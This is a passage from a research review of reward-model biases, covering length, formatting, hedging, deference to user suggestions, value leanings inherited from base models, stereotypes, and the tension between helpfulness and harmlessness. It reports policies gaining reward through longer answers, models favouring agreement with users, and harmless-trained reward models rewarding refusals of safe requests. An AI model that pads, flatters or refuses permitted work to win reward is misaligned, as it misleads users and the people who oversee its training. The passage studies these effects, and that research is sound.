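Rewriting works best for attributes that a language model can reverse without losing information, such as warmth or formality. It is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o cost about $60. It can also use the policy's own responses, so the estimates reflect the mix of attributes that the reward model will score in training. People can judge the same pairs, as in the study of flattery, jargon and vagueness described later.

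A factorial design is better than RATE for attributes such as length, accuracy or candour, where the facts must be controlled, because the researcher decides what each version contains. It is also better for measuring interactions, such as whether candour affects the reward less in long replies. Splitting RATE's estimates by the length of the original would not isolate the effect of length, because long originals differ from short ones in many other ways.

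The two methods can be combined by having a language model rewrite each real response in all eight combinations of length, warmth and candour, using a fixed list of facts to include. Each version has then been rewritten once, so routine corrections cancel out when the versions are compared, and the regression for a factorial experiment gives the weights, interactions and exchange rates. The facts in each version still need checking, particularly in the short ones, where the model is most likely to omit something.

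## Length, formatting and tone: how much they weigh

Length is the best-studied style attribute because it is easy to measure and because early policies became noticeably wordier when developers trained them on reward models. The evidence on formatting and tone is newer and more limited.

### Early evidence from training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward a policy gains in training comes from longer responses. They trained a reward model on each of three preference datasets, then trained a policy with each reward model, starting from language models with 7 billion parameters. In WebGPT, people compared answers to questions. In Stack, the preferred answer was the one with more upvotes on a technical forum. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, with instructions that made one worse.

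They sorted the responses from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide. The share of the reward gain that length doesn't explain is then

$$\frac{\sum_b n_b\,\big(\bar r_b^{\text{after}} - \bar r_b^{\text{before}}\big)}{\Delta R\,\sum_b n_b}$$

where $n_b$ is the number of responses in band $b$, $\bar r_b$ is their average reward and $\Delta R$ is the overall gain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
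|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Correlation of score and length within a prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Pairs in which the longer response was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |

On WebGPT, almost the entire gain came from length. That figure is uncertain because the responses from before and after training hardly overlapped in length, so few length bands contained many of both. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy kept the lengths closer together, and the share of the gain not due to length was then 15%. On Stack, that share may be high partly because responses were already close to the maximum length. The method also counts any useful content that longer responses add as an effect of length.

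In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a reward model trained on Anthropic's HH dataset. They plotted its scores for 4,000 responses against length and described the correlation as strong. But their plot pools responses to different prompts, so some of the trend may come from prompts that call for long answers. The correlations in the table are better evidence, because Singhal and colleagues calculated them from sets of eight responses to the same prompt.

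Even a high correlation within prompts doesn't show that length has too large a weight. Suppose a reward model has learned only that longer responses win 56% of the time. Its scores would correlate almost perfectly with length, though its length weight would match the annotators' choices. The WebGPT reward model was close to this. Its accuracy was 61.5%, and always picking the longer response would have been right 55.7% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues retrained it on data in which longer and shorter responses won equally often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%.

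Balancing the data had a different effect on RLCD, where accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1% but the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Imbalance in the data therefore can't fully explain that correlation. Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs through training. The reward models had low confidence on most pairs, and when they ranked a pair confidently, they tended to favor the longer response. Most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter response was labeled as better.

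In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewards only closeness to a target length $L$:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

LLM judges standing in for people preferred the policy trained for length to the starting policy in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on real reward models did only about as well, winning 58%, 58% and 63%. But the judges weren't just favoring longer responses. On WebGPT, the policy trained for length averaged 118 tokens. Taking the longest of eight responses from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length must have changed something else as well. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more.

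### Length in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* tested five scalar reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one is from AllenAI, and the fifth is an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. All but the OpenAssistant model were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

In the padded mathematics test mentioned earlier, each reward model first compared a correct answer with an incorrect one of similar length (about 171 and 184 words on average), then compared the same incorrect answer with a correct one padded to about 477 words. If padding has no effect, the model should pick the correct answer equally often both times. The last three columns show how score correlates with length.

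| Reward model | Correct picked, unpadded | Correct picked, padded | Prompts pooled | Within prompts, general | Within prompts, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

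DeBERTa has the well-known bias toward longer answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones when their lengths are similar, but it picks the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer is much longer. The four newer models are less accurate when the correct answer is much longer, and the accuracy of AllenAI's model drops by 25 points. The paper attributes this to developers overcorrecting when they curated training data to remove the preference for verbosity.

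These four models don't consistently prefer shorter answers. On general instructions, the three Skywork models still give slightly higher scores to longer responses to the same prompt, and only AllenAI's model tends to favor shorter ones. The mathematics test also may not isolate the effect of length, because it compares an original answer with a single rewrite by an 8-billion-parameter model. Any clumsy sentences or mistakes introduced in the rewrite would lower the score too, as in the typo example earlier.

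### Confidence, agreement and the order of options

These tests measure tone mostly as confidence and agreement with the user. To test confidence, the researchers used four sets of questions and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some of the answers. To test agreement, they added a suggested answer to the user's message, using only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion.

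| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges | Picks the user's wrong suggestion | Picks the user's correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |

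The first column compares a hedged correct answer with a direct wrong one. For the newer models, a seven-word hedge cancelled the advantage of being right in roughly a quarter of the questions. The answers were only a sentence long, so the hedge made up much of the text and might matter less in a full reply.

When both answers were wrong, the reward models usually picked the one that expressed no doubt. Skywork-Llama-8B picked the hedged answer for only 0.7% of the mathematics questions and at most 10% in each of the other sets. The exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions, where it picked the hedged answer 62.6% of the time.

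A wrong suggestion from the user changed the newer models' top-ranked answer in 24% to 58% of cases. DeBERTa's changed in 63% of cases, but that may not all be deference. When the user suggested the correct answer, which DeBERTa had already ranked first without a suggestion, it ranked that answer first again only 60% of the time, so its rankings may simply be unstable when the prompt changes.

When a question lists several possible answers, their order can affect a scalar reward model, though the order of responses can't. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. When the prompt listed the options in a sentence, Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy differed by 24 points between first and last place on mathematics, but not at all on a collection of reasoning tasks.

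### Text that resembles one language model's

*One Bias After Another* also includes a test for a less obvious kind of style. For each of ten language models, the researchers calculated how probable that model found a response, then subtracted the median for the other nine:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m - \operatorname{median}_{p \neq m}\, s_p$$

Here $s_m$ is the average log-probability per byte under language model $m$. A high $\Delta s_m$ means the text is unusually typical of that model. The researchers correlated this measure with reward over 4,800 responses.

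The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. There is mixed evidence that reward models favour text like their own base model's. The correlation with the base model is 0.19 for Skywork-Llama-8B, but only 0.06 for Skywork-Qwen-8B and −0.05 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. The test also doesn't control for quality. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct assigns higher probability to good answers than the other language models do, a reward model whose scores didn't depend on style would show the same correlation.

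The researchers then tried to remove each bias by finding a single direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracked the attribute, and subtracting it. This worked well for length and hedging. AllenAI's 25-point loss from padding shrank to about 6 points, and hedging then lowered no reward model's accuracy by more than 2 points. The correction reduced the effect of option order in only some reward models. Agreement with the user was hard to correct, because the correction also made the reward models less likely to accept a correct suggestion. The paper also classes model-specific style as hard to correct.

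### Tests that set style against substance

All of these tests change one attribute at a time. Another approach is to give the better response the worse style and see which response the reward model scores higher. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,327 prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the responses, so a reward model couldn't favour the better one just because a stronger model had written it. To make the worse chat responses, the researchers induced GPT-4o to insert factual errors, which people then checked. For code and mathematics, they sampled answers until they had a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the worse response either refuses a harmless request or complies with a harmful one.

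Each response comes in three styles: a short summary, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. There are therefore nine ways to pair a better response with a worse one. The normal condition averages accuracy over the three pairings with matching styles. The hard condition averages it over the three where the worse response has the more elaborate style, and the easy condition averages it over the three where the better response does. The table shows accuracy for some of the nearly 40 reward models tested.

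| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 86.5% | 71.3% | 43.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% |

Skywork's model had the highest overall average but scored below 50% in the hard condition, where style favoured the wrong answer. A few models did better in the hard condition than in the easy one. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, for example, scored 69.4% in the hard condition and 57.5% in the easy one, so it seems to favour plainer text.

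Comparing the plain-text and Markdown versions doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of formatting. In the safety prompts, the better response averages 172 tokens in plain text and 385 with Markdown. Formatting symbols alone would hardly account for that difference, so GPT-4o probably removed some content when it removed the formatting.

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent scores for five scalar reward models, tested on the hard condition and two newer sets before any correction was applied. The first new set, JudgeBiasBench, is a 2026 benchmark with a category for superficial biases, which covers length, appeals to authority, visual presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The second, Arena-StyleConflict, contains 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which the voter rejected a reply that was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had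 at least as much formatting.

| Reward model | Hard: chat | Hard: code | Hard: maths | Hard: safety | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 31.5% | 55.3% | 49.0% | 83.9% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 25.6% | 25.7% | 93.7% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% | 79.1% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 24.9% | 66.8% | 76.7% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
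| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 32.3% | 31.4% | 89.9% | 34.1% | 70.1% |

Reward models have improved somewhat since 2024. With the four subjects weighted equally, as in RM-Bench's own averages, the small Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 55% in the hard condition, compared with 46.6% for a predecessor more than four times its size. Part of that gain may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test, because RM-Mistral-7B and InternLM2-7B also scored 2 to 3 points higher in the newer run. On chat, all five reward models still usually preferred the more elaborate wrong answer.

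The Arena-StyleConflict scores look even worse, but the way the set was selected makes them hard to interpret. Suppose 60% of voters would choose the longer reply in every eligible pair. The set then contains only votes from the other 40%, and a reward model that perfectly predicted the majority's choice would score zero. Low accuracy shows that a reward model seldom matches voters who went against length and formatting. To find out whether it weighs length more than voters do, researchers would need to include the pairs in which the longer reply won.

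### What accuracy on these pairs measures

A reward model passes a hard pair if the better response's advantage in substance affects the score more than the worse response's advantage in style. Accuracy is the share of hard pairs the model passes. It shows whether style outweighed a given gap in quality, but not by how much.

Suppose a correct answer adds 1.0 to the reward in every pair. A reward model that adds 1.1 for elaborate style fails every hard pair, as does one that adds 5, while one that adds 0.9 passes them all. Models with very different exchange rates can therefore have the same accuracy, and a small change in the exchange rate can move accuracy from 0 to 100%. The high safety scores in the table fit this account, because the difference between refusing a dangerous request and helping with it is much larger than the difference made by one planted error. The scores don't show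 that style has less weight in safety prompts.

It is possible to get a rough exchange rate from all three conditions by making further assumptions. Suppose that when styles match, the better response's lead in score follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the more elaborate style always adds $b$. Then

$$\text{normal} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu}{\sigma}\right), \quad \text{hard} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu - b}{\sigma}\right), \quad \text{easy} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{\mu + b}{\sigma}\right)$$

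where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 2024 scores, the ratio $b/\mu$ is about 0.6 for Nemotron, 1.0 for Skywork and 1.8 for RM-Mistral-7B. In other words, the advantage in style was worth about as much to Skywork's model as the average advantage in substance. These figures are crude, because they mix four subjects with very different gaps in quality, as well as small and large differences in style.

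The scores themselves are much more informative. RM-Bench has six responses per prompt, one for each combination of correctness and style, so it is already a small factorial experiment. A researcher could get the weights directly by regressing a reward model's scores on correctness and style, with an intercept for each prompt.

Accuracy measures only whether a reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one, not how much an error or a change in style moves the score. In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. Adding seven words about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. The error lowered the score by 0.01 and the extra words raised it by 0.19,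 so the longer sentence could have contained a much worse error and still scored higher than the correct one.

RM-Bench's hard condition may still be useful for choosing a reward model. Liu, Yao and colleagues compared four reward models' accuracy on RM-Bench with how well policies trained on those models performed on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. With only four reward models, this is weak evidence. The comparison also used the normal condition for code, and the hard condition only for the other tasks.

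### The dispute over length bias

Some of reward models' preference for length reflects what people prefer. The longer response won 56% to 63% of the time in the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, and Chatbot Arena's voters favoured longer replies even after adjustment for formatting. A reward model that gave length no weight would therefore predict these people's choices less well. These results don't show whether people preferred the extra words or the information in them.

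The evidence suggests that information matters more than length. Hu and colleagues found that pasting the same response three times lowered an LLM judge's preference for it, and RATE's estimates of the effect of length on three reward models were much smaller than the naive estimates. The newer models in *One Bias After Another* penalize padding, at least in mathematics. RM-Bench's hard condition, often cited as proof of style bias, also involves content. Its short, correct chat responses average 40 tokens, while the detailed wrong ones average more than 400. Someone could reasonably prefer a long answer with one subtle error if it covers points that the short one leaves out. The benchmark counts that choice as a mistake, which is fair for a test of factual accuracy but doesn't isolate the effect of length.

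Still, content doesn't explain everything. The extra words about Schrödinger's cat convey almost nothing, and DeBERTa's preference for padded answers is plainly a bias.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of measurement. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation between score and length is 0.27 when prompts are pooled, 0.13 within general prompts and 0.02 within mathematics prompts. The model also picks correct answers less often when they are padded. Someone could therefore cite the same reward model as evidence for length bias, for its absence or for its reverse. The correlation within prompts is the most relevant to training and selection, but it includes any effect of the extra content in longer responses.

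Even a small correlation between score and length can matter when a reward model is used to choose among many candidates. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.13, the highest-scoring of 64 responses will on average be about 0.3 standard deviations longer than a typical one. With the 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, it would be about 1.7 standard deviations longer. On this measure, the newer models still have a length bias, though a much smaller one than the early models had.

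## Values: how much they weigh, and against what

A writer can make almost any reply fifty words longer, but honesty has no comparable unit. Telling a friend that a dry cake is delicious and telling a patient that an expired drug is safe are each one lie, but a reward model shouldn't subtract the same amount for both. The measured weight of a value depends on how serious a breach the researcher wrote, so readers need the examples to interpret it.

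Values also appear in a reply only through its wording. Showing respect for someone's autonomy adds words and often warmth, so labels for values can end up tracking tone. The values overlap with one another too. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), a study of how language models rank competing values, defines honesty as being truthful, calibrated and transparent about uncertainty, and acknowledges that this definition overlaps with its separate value of transparency.

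Most prompts don't put values in conflict. When someone asks for help with a spreadsheet, nearly every sensible answer is honest and harmless, so the scores can't show how much weight the reward model gives to either value. *Constitutional Value Potentials* uses requests that set two values against each other, such as privacy and autonomy, or honesty and wellbeing. The same requests would work for testing a reward model, with one response written to favor each value.

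### Single-word answers

The most direct evidence on values in scalar reward models comes from one-word answers, which can hardly differ in length, formatting or structure. In the token search described at the start, Christian and colleagues ranked every possible single-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so their results also show which answers a reward model scores lowest.

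A small reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs, profanities and words for violence. Another from the same developer, based on Meta's Llama, gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggest that the first pattern reflects training for harmlessness and the second reflects training for helpfulness.

The Llama-based model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score out of about 128,000 tokens. The researchers attribute this to identity groups appearing disproportionately often in the unsafe or rejected responses in preference data. If that is right, the low score is a form of omitted-variable bias, in which the reward model penalizes the word for the abuse that tends to surround it.

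Scores for single words are an unreliable guide to a model's values, partly because the reward models also overvalued common words. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared groups of words. It used 263 words that psychologists had sorted into agency, which concerns achieving individual goals ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family"). It ranked these words by their scores from the same ten reward models on the same 54 prompts. Half of the prompts asked for something like the greatest thing ever, and half for the worst.

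On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d between 0.40 and 0.43). On the negative prompts, both differences reversed. The reversal is important because a reward model that scored "love" highly everywhere, perhaps because the word is common, would also have ranked it highly as the worst thing ever.

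The contrast is relative, however. The table shows how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to each group, averaged over the reward models.

| Base model | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words at the top. They favour agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models.

A second word list, based on moral foundations theory, gave less consistent results. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But on negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity stayed the same, which suggests that they come at least partly from how the models score those words in general and not from the models'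 values.

### How the base model shapes the scores

If the base model causes the difference, the difference should exist before anyone trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions.

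They also turned the gap between two language models into a reward model. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy has a known solution, in which the probability of each response is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, one can treat any language model $\pi_2$ as the result of training another, $\pi_1$, on the reward

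$$r_{1\to2}(x,y) = c(x) + k\,\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}$$

where $k$ is a positive constant and $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This formula gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. The researchers therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Suppose a junk token has a probability of one in a billion under the first model and one in a million under the second. Its log-ratio is 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. A word whose probability rises from 0.05 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 2.1 but a weighted score of 0.47.

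When Gemma was the first model and Llama the second, "Freedom" had the highest score in their shared vocabulary and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

Training on more preference data narrows the gap. The researchers trained their own reward models from the two small base models, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's dataset, the gap was widest at the start of training, shrank early on, and levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

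That threshold may not hold for other models or training methods. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen models favoured communion even more than those based on Gemma, and training on 100,000 pairs didn't close the gap with either of the other two families. Another team's published Gemma and Llama reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may also preserve its leanings. The threshold might also be lower if the whole network were trained, because the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters and full training might have changed the scores more.

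A likely reason the base model's leaning towards agency or communion persists is that few preference pairs contain responses that differ in how much they emphasise independence or relationships. Training changes a reward model's scores where the preference data contradict them. If the data rarely contradict the leaning, it reduces accuracy only slightly and can remain after training.

### From one word to a full reply

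A reward model that ranks "freedom" above "love" as the greatest thing ever won't necessarily give a higher score to advice that puts a career ahead of a marriage. The score for a one-word answer measures how well the word fits the question. It doesn't involve a trade-off between values, and nearly all of the words tested were possible answers to a question that has no correct one. These rankings don't show whether the preference would persist in a 300-word reply, where accuracy and relevance also affect the score.

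Christian and colleagues point out that the 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers several tokens long. This is limited support, because the search used a method from jailbreaking research, and such methods usually find strings that no chatbot would write. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It cites work in which language models' value priorities shifted when the test moved from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

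It would be easy to test whether the base model affects how a reward model scores ordinary advice. A researcher could write pairs of full replies to prompts such as "Should I take the job abroad or stay near my parents?", matched for length, warmth and detail, with one reply emphasising the person's ambitions and the other the family. The researcher could then compare the scores from Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models trained on the same data. Varying the length in a further experiment would allow the size of any effect to be expressed as an equivalent difference in word count.

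### Helpfulness and harmlessness

To study conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, researchers can train reward models on each value separately. Tanwar and Atanasova did this in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), using the helpful half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, the harmless half, or both. They trained each of six small language models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families three times on each version of the data, which gave 54 scalar reward models. The table shows average accuracy on some of their tests.

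| Test | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions (AlpacaEval, hard) | 95.6% | 15.9% | 94.2% |
| Offensive requests, where refusing is right | 18.7% | 99.0% | 87.0% |
| Dangerous requests, where refusing is right | 0.2% | 95.8% | 41.6% |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous, where answering is right | 91.4% | 5.8% | 63.9% |
| Wrong answers that look helpful (LLMBar, neighbor) | 23.5% | 74.3% | 21.4% |

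The mixed models lose almost nothing on ordinary instructions and fairly little on offensive requests. They lose a lot on dangerous requests, which they should refuse, and on safe requests that sound dangerous, which they should answer. These are the prompts on which the two halves of the data conflict. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' jailbreak test, which used the same dataset, the combined model also fell between the other two.

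The harmless-only models appear to have learned to reward refusal more than harm avoidance. They preferred the refusal 96% to 99% of the time when refusing was right, but also about 94% of the time when answering was safe. A regression that labelled refusals as "harmless" would estimate a very large weight on harmlessness in these models, but that weight would reflect something closer to a preference for refusing.

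Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the last row that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers. A simpler explanation is that the harmless-only models give lower scores to responses that look helpful, as they seem to do on AlpacaEval, where they preferred the worse response in 84% of the pairs. Scoring this way would favor the better response on a test where it looks less helpful, even if the models were no more robust to misleading answers.

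The researchers measure how much the mixed models lose using retention, which is the share of items ranked correctly by at least one specialised model that the mixed model also ranks correctly. Retention averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. But the specialised models are often close to opposites, so at least one of them is right on nearly every item, and retention is then almost the same as the mixed model's accuracy. For dangerous requests, for example, retention is 0.43 and accuracy is 41.6%.

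The researchers then took the 10% of neurons most active on each kind of data and found that the sets for helpfulness and harmlessness overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the neurons specific to one value changed accuracy by about one point at most. When the researchers copied in the shared neurons' activity from the two specialised models, the effects tended to go in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks but showed hardly any pattern on helpfulness tasks.

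Larger reward models might separate the two values better. These models scored only 35% to 40% on one of the two mathematics tests, whatever their training data, and some of the interference could occur because both values share a model's limited capacity.

### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) examines whether reward models that do well on standard benchmarks also avoid social stereotypes. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models and analysed five prominent scalar reward models in depth. One of their tests, StereoSet, gives a short context and two plausible continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. The figures in the table, converted from the published log-odds, show how often Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 preferred the continuation that contradicts the stereotype.

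| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Contradicting continuation preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The model looks neutral overall only because opposite tendencies cancel out. All five models favoured gender stereotypes to some degree, and four of the five favoured stereotypes about professions and avoided those about race. The religion figures are uncertain because there are few pairs.

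Reward models that avoid stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. A second comparison paired a stereotypical but coherent sentence with one unrelated to the context. Four of the five models chose the coherent sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, but InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, chose the irrelevant one in 56%. Across 16 reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to prefer the coherent sentence less (a correlation of 0.63).

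But InternLM2's trade-off between relevance and stereotypes depended on the prompt. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez explicitly asked for a continuation of the text, the model scored the coherent sentence higher in about 87% of pairs and leaned slightly towards stereotypes. The prompt mattered even more in another of their tests, where INF-ORM-70B's accuracy on everyday moral judgements rose from 39% to over 99% when they asked for what the test measured. A reward model can therefore score low on a value because the prompt didn't indicate that the value was relevant.

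The researchers also report that different tests for gender bias gave conflicting results. ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet, but it appeared almost unbiased on WinoGender, which swaps "he" and "she" in sentences about people's jobs. Both results can be true, because a reward model that prefers "she" for nurses as often as it prefers "he" for engineers is stereotyped but has no overall preference for either pronoun.

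Twenty-four of the models had published RewardBench scores, and the table gives rank correlations between those scores and the social measures. Eleven of the 24 are language models trained directly on preferences. The researchers scored these with an implicit reward like the log-ratio above, so the last column covers only the 13 dedicated reward models.

| Measure | All 24 | Dedicated reward models |
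|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on safety, morality and ethics | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Avoiding racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoiding religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Avoiding gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |

A high RewardBench score is some evidence that a reward model avoids racial and religious stereotypes, but almost no evidence about whether it avoids gender stereotypes. The correlation for race seems to come from differences between families of base models, because it disappeared when each of the 24 models was compared only with others from the same family. This fits the finding that reward models inherit leanings from their base models, but newer families also come with newer preference data, which could explain the differences too.

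### When value and style point to different answers

The studies so far set values against each other or against relevance. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sets them against surface features. It tested how nine language models predicted a user's choices, but didn't test reward models.

Each prompt began with 5, 20 or 40 choices by the same user that always paired a value with the same surface feature. For example, the user might always choose an AI agent that avoids harm and speaks formally over one that promotes justice and speaks informally. The final question swapped the styles, offering an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice. Both answers fit the earlier choices equally well, so the model's answer shows whether it follows the value or the surface feature.

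The models followed the value in 30% of about 105,000 trials, and every model did so less than half the time. The number of examples made almost no difference. Larger models were slightly less likely to follow the value than smaller ones from the same family. Some of the surface features, such as whether an agent adapts to its user or behaves consistently, concern more than style.

Does 0.30 mean that the models put little weight on values? Suppose a model notices the value pattern with probability $d_v$ and the surface pattern with probability $d_s$. If it notices only one, it follows that one. If it notices both, it follows the value with probability $\lambda$, and if it notices neither, it guesses. The share of answers that follow the value is then

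$$d_v(1-d_s) + \lambda\,d_v d_s + \tfrac12(1-d_v)(1-d_s)$$

Two models can score 0.30 for different reasons, and the benchmark's main result can't distinguish them. One model always detects both patterns but follows the value only 30% of the time. The other gives the two equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$) but detects the surface pattern 90% of the time and the value only 50% of the time.

Other results favour the second explanation. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told the models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 0.33. A model that had recognised the value but given it less weight should have changed many more answers. When the researchers stated which values the options involved, language models matched them accurately. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate to 0.25, and the reasoning often mentioned surface features. The rate also varied by value, reaching 0.51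 for tradition, and was higher for values that the models rated as distinctive. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in inferring the value.

People might also find the inference hard. In the human checks, participants correctly predicted 91% of choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. This result confirms that the options express the values, but it doesn't measure how often people would infer the value from the examples.

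Researchers could adapt the design to reward models by training one model on pairs in which the value and the style always occur together, and a second on pairs in which the style varies independently of the value. If the second model learns to reward the value and the first rewards mainly style, then the value was learnable, and the first model relied on style because it was easier to learn.

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two scalar reward models from Skywork and four LLM judges on 165,888 comparisons, and called both kinds "reward models". For questions on subjects such as family and immigration, GPT-4o wrote replies that implied opposite values, then rewrote them in 16 styles that varied in length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. The reward models had to choose the reply that suited a particular user. With no information about the user, they leaned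 towards secular values and towards long, confident replies.

Given a full profile of the user, the best model was right about 75% of the time. When the user's values and style preferences favoured different replies, the models tended to follow style. Recognition may again be part of the reason, since a profile had about 200 statements about the user's values, few of them relevant to the question, and only four about style. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy exceeded 99%, partly because Ghate and colleagues had discarded conversations that GPT-4.1 got wrong with such profiles.

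Without a profile, the recognition problem mostly goes away, because the model doesn't have to infer anything about a user. Regressing the two Skywork models' scores on each reply's stance and style, with an intercept for each question, would estimate their default trade-offs, such as how much extra length changes the score as much as a secular stance does.

### Informing and being kind

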